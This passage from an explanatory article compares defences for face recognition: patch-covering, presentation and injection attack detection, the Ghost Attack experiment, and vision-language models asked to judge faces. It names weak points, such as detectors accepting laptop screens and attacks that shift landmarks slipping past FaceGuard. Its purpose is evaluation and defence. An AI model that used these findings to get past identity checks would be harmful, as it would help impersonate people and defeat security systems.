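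The attack could also change each pixel by only up to 30% of the brightness range, while printed glasses can have any colour. The adaptive test used a system that classified each face as one of 100 people instead of comparing embeddings.

RADAP covers patches instead of rejecting images, so it has no false alarm rate in the usual sense. Covering too much did not noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The recogniser was 94.01% accurate with the grid and 94.09% accurate with no defence.

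### Checking how the camera got the picture

If Ben holds a perfect photograph of Ann in front of a phone, none of the detectors above should reject it, because the photograph has realistic features and no adversarial alteration. Presentation attack detection instead tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It may check for the texture of paper or a screen, measure depth, or prompt the user to blink or turn their head.

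Injection attack detection tests whether the image came from the camera. An attacker may replace the camera's output with an image file, leaving no paper or screen to detect. The app could check for software that imitates a camera, or accept only images that a trusted camera has signed with a cryptographic key. A signature does not verify what was in front of the camera, so injection detection cannot replace a test for a live person.

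This table shows what each check should do if it works as intended:

| Input | Check on facial parts | Presentation attack detection | Injection attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed photograph of Ann | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| A faintly altered photograph sent in place of the camera's output | Accepts | May accept | Rejects |
| A live person in patterned glasses | Rejects only if the glasses hide or distort a part | May accept | Accepts |
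| An abstract pattern held up to the camera | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| A faintly altered photograph uploaded with a passport application | Accepts | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The two capture checks could stop many faint digital alterations without having to detect them. Someone who can only stand in front of a secure camera cannot change individual pixels, so he is limited to what Wang and colleagues call physical attacks. But capture checks help little with old photograph archives or services that accept uploaded files.

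*Ghost Attack*, which places a reflected face between a person and the camera, tested presentation attack detectors, morph detectors and recognisers. Morph detectors look for pictures blended from two people's faces. The experiment covered 100 identities and 8,482 video frames, and gave these results:

| What the image had to get past | Setting | Share of attack frames that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
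| Three presentation attack detectors | 1% false alarm rate | 79.8–96.3% |
| Four morph detectors | 3% false alarm rate | 16.0–61.2% |
| Five recognisers, matching the projected person | 1% false match rate | 0–7.3% |

These separate rates do not show how many frames would have passed all three stages. The match rates are also low for an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular person. ArcFace accepted 13.67% of frames as somebody else, but nearly all of these matched a third person rather than the one in the reflection. In a collection of 100 people, a 1% false match rate produces many such matches by chance.

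A more serious problem with the experiment is that the "attackers" were photographs on a laptop screen, which the researchers used instead of live people for convenience and to make the test repeatable. A presentation attack detector should reject a screen even without a reflection, but these three accepted 89.8% to 95% of the frames with no reflection. Adding a reflection slightly increased acceptance for one detector and reduced it for the other two. The researchers argue that live subjects would not have changed their main conclusions, but the results mostly show that these detectors were bad at recognising screens.

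None of these detectors used a depth sensor. A phone that measures depth might have registered the laptop screen as flat, but that would not show whether it could detect a reflection in front of a real face.

### Asking a model whether the face is real

Instead of training a new detector, a company could show the face to a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and ask in plain words whether anything looks wrong. In principle, the model could also give a reason, such as a missing eyebrow or the edge of a screen.

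*LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) tested nine such models on presentation attacks. Each model received an image and had to say whether it was genuine or an attack, with a score from 0 to 1. The researchers gave them no special training for the task. The main measure was the average of two error rates:

average error = (share of attacks accepted + share of genuine images rejected) / 2

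For example, a model that accepts 60% of attacks and rejects 20% of genuine images has an average error of 40%. So does a model that accepts 20% of attacks and rejects 60% of genuine images, although it would be far more annoying to use. Random guessing gives an average error of 50%.

The nine models' average errors were between 35% and 50%. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* concludes that the ability to reason in words does not replace training the model's image-processing network on the task. The largest of the nine models had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial systems might do better.

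This was also not quite a test of checking facial features in words, because the instruction called for only a verdict and a score and did not mention eyes, noses or mouths. Separate questions such as "Are both eyes visible?" might work better, at least for large faults. They would not help with a faint alteration that leaves every feature looking normal.

Some of these models may also retain too little facial detail. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) used embeddings from vision-language models to match faces. At a 1% false match rate on LFW, a model with about 4 billion parameters recognised 96.2% of genuine pairs, while one with 38 billion recognised only 47.5%, so a larger model is not necessarily better at detecting small differences between faces. To detect blended faces, the same study trained a simple classifier on the embeddings instead of asking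 the models a question, so the detector gives no explanation in words.

### What naming the parts could add

The published results do not allow a fair ranking of all these methods. AUC does not give a false alarm rate, RADAP does not reject images, and the studies used different photographs and attacks. Some differences are still clear:

| Method | Adversarial images used in training | What it could show a guard | False alarm rate | Result against an attacker who used the defence |
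|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMask, on objects | None | Missing or unexpected parts | 9.66% | Not tested |
| AmI | None | That the two copies disagreed | 9.91% | Failed to catch Carlini's selected images |
| Massoli and colleagues | Three known attacks | An unusual path through the layers | Varies with the threshold | Not tested |
| FaceGuard | Made by its own generator | A map of the pixels it would change | 0.31% | Not tested |
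| Self-perturbation detector | None, only artificial noise | The most suspicious area | Varies with the threshold | Attacks targeted ArcFace only |
| RADAP | One attack method | The area it covered | Does not reject images | 81.8–91.2% correct with the grid |

An explanation does not have to name facial features, since a guard can understand a highlighted patch on someone's forehead. FaceGuard's map is less reliable, because the changes its purifier made only partly matched the actual alterations (average cosine similarity 0.52). A guard can confirm a message such as "no mouth found" more easily than a map of faint changes, but most of the alterations FaceGuard catches leave the mouth in place.

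Checks on named facial features could help most where the learned detectors are weak. Of the 46 altered faces that FaceGuard missed, 44 came from the attack that shifts landmarks. A test of facial proportions might catch some of these, although FaceGuard already caught more than 99% of that attack's images. FaceGuard also learned only to separate real faces from altered ones, so its response to a picture with no face is hard to predict, and a check for facial parts would be a sensible addition for such pictures.

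A direct test would train the same face detector with and without part labels, then attack both versions with full knowledge of the defence. In object recognition, Sitawarin and colleagues found that part models withstood attacks better than ordinary networks, but their tests did not make clear how much of the advantage came from the part labels.
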